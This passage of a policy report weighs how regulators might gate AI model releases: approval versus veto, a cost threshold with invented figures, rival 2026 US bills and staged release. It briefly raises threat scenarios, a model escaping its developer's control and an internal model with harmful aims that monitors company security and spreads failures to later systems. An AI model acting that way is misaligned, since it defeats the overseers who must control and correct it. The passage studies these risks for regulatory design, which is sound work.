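| Few companies can evade the rules | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies make secret sales difficult | Some development could happen unreported or abroad, though large training runs need computing centres that a regulator could monitor |

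Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the most important mismatch may be the difficulty of measuring risk. Drug trials can set a statistical limit on how often a side effect occurs because later patients resemble those in the trials, but attackers' requests needn't resemble those in a test. Red-teaming is closer to regulators' stress tests of financial firms, which cover only the scenarios somebody has imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

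Nevertheless, Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. A 1906 US law let officials inspect and remove most drugs only after they went on sale. The US added review before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof that a drug works in 1962. AI regulators could likewise begin with reporting and inspections, then add approval as tests improve. Some of the gaps have narrowed since the paper appeared in 2024, because several states now require large developers to report serious incidents and embedded evaluators have begun to see companies' internal work. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach is risky because the worst disasters might leave no chance to learn from them.

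### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator who can stop releases will sometimes let a dangerous model through and sometimes hold back a safe one. How cautious to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm that holding back a dangerous model would prevent, and *C* the cost of holding back a safe one. On average, it is better to hold the model back if

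*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose holding back a safe model costs $1 billion. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model soon after trouble began, the harm might be $10 billion, and the regulator should hold the model back if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the company published the weights, the harm could continue for years and reach $100 billion, which would lower the threshold to 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%.

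Suppose also that one in 50 new models is dangerous, and that the regulator can use the weak and strong tests from the earlier example. The weak test flags 40% of dangerous models, the strong test flags 95%, and each wrongly flags 2% of safe models. All these figures are invented.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Model the company can withdraw | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
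| No test | 2% | Release | Hold back |
| Good result on the weak test | 1.2% | Release | Hold back |
| Good result on the strong test | 0.1% | Release | Release |
| Bad result on the weak test | 29% | Hold back | Hold back |
| Bad result on the strong test | 49% | Hold back | Hold back |

With these figures, only a bad result justifies holding back a model that the company can withdraw, so a veto is enough. A model whose weights will be public should stay unpublished until it has passed a strong test, so it needs an approval rule.

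Much of the disagreement about gates is about how large the harm would be. Someone who expected $100 billion of harm even from a model that the company could withdraw would want to require approval for that kind of model as well as for those it couldn't withdraw. Someone who expected only $1 billion from either kind would allow the release of both even after a bad result, because the limit would be 50%.

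When the weak test gives a bad result, the model is actually safe about seven times in ten. A block based on such a test should therefore lead quickly to a better test, not to a permanent ban.

### Who should have to go to court?

Two American proposals from autumn 2026 would let the government stop a model, but they differ on who has to persuade a judge. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the first, a draft by Senate negotiators, who hadn't published a text. The second is a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Politico obtained it and published it in October.

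| | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first decision | The government | A federal court |
| Who has to go to court | The company, to lift a block | The Commerce Department, to obtain one |
| What would presumably happen during the case | The model stays off the market unless the court suspends the block | The company can release the model or keep selling it unless the court steps in |
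| What justifies a block | The government judges the model unsafe, but the negotiators hadn't settled how much power it would have | A foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm |

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. But the talks had stalled by September 29. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the committee wouldn't act before the November election.

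Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves.

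Requiring proof of imminent risk makes the government less likely to hold back a safe model and more likely to let a dangerous one through. In the invented example, a bad result on the weak test leaves a 29% chance that the model is dangerous, which would justify holding it back but might not convince a judge that disaster was imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public (*C* in the formula). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available (*H*).

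Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role, arguing that a power to halt models is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that the government can never use the power, and compared the procedure to urgent action against workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that US workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to block the model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

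If a court case took 60 days, a safe model would lose 60 days of sales under the Senate draft, while a dangerous one could be available for 60 days under Anthropic's. For a model with public weights, an order that arrives a day after publication is useless. One compromise would be to let the government impose a short hold, perhaps two weeks, that ends automatically unless a court extends it. The government would have to show a judge its evidence quickly, but it wouldn't have to win the case while the model was spreading.

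### Release in stages

A regulator could also avoid a single yes-or-no decision by letting a company release a model in stages, to more people as the evidence improves.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside testers | It has secured the weights and isolated the test systems |
| 2 | A few thousand vetted customers, such as security teams | Testers found no grave danger that the safeguards fail to contain |
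| 3 | The public, through the company's own service | The safeguards held up in use, and the company can detect misuse |
| 4 | Anyone who downloads the weights | The model would be acceptably safe even without its safeguards |

In a staged release, a model could start helping defenders while tests continued, which reduces the harm from delay. After a bad result, the model could stay at its current stage instead of being banned outright. The condition for entering the last stage is much stricter than the others because the company can't go back to an earlier stage afterward.

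Small stages will miss rare problems, however. If one user in 10,000 would discover a dangerous use, the chance that at least one of 1,000 early customers discovers it is only

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 10%

Vetted customers are also less likely to look for one. A second stage without apparent problems is therefore only modest evidence that the third will be safe.

Companies may also neglect the conditions of an approval once they have it. Drug approval has stages, from small trials to studies after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by making each permission expire unless the company delivers the promised evidence. That would work for an online service, but not for weights that people have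 already downloaded.

### Risks that a release gate misses

Much of the danger from an AI model can arise before or after its public release, so a test required at release can miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore think that AI regulation should resemble banking regulation more than drug regulation. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does, while a lapse at a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Similarly, an AI company can weaken a filter after approval or give a model more computing time for each answer. Requiring fresh approval for every such change would overwhelm the regulator with trivial updates, but requiring it only for "new models" would let companies argue about what counts as new.

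A model can also be dangerous before release, while the company is using it internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model with harmful aims that helps to build later models or monitor the company's security, so that one failure spreads to other systems. A rule that only blocks public release wouldn't have covered the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A strict rule could make this problem worse, because a company that couldn't sell its most capable model could still use it for research, and might keep it internal for longer, with no outside check.

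The signatories of the letter to the Senate want outsiders to examine models before internal deployment as well. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether even some development, such as a large training run, should need approval. An unreleased AI model poses more risk than a failed drug sitting on a shelf, because somebody could steal the model and use it. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its abilities are hardest to judge during training. It would be more practical for testers to examine the model in isolation before the company connects it to live systems or lets it run experiments without close supervision.

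Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to the company as a whole. It might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in every model it was training, storing or using, and whenever it made a decision likely to add substantial risk. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from disclosure to licensing like that for nuclear power plants, so their approach could include a veto over risky internal uses. To enforce such a veto, a regulator would probably need inspectors inside the company, since outsiders can't see when its staff start using a new model or what they let it do.
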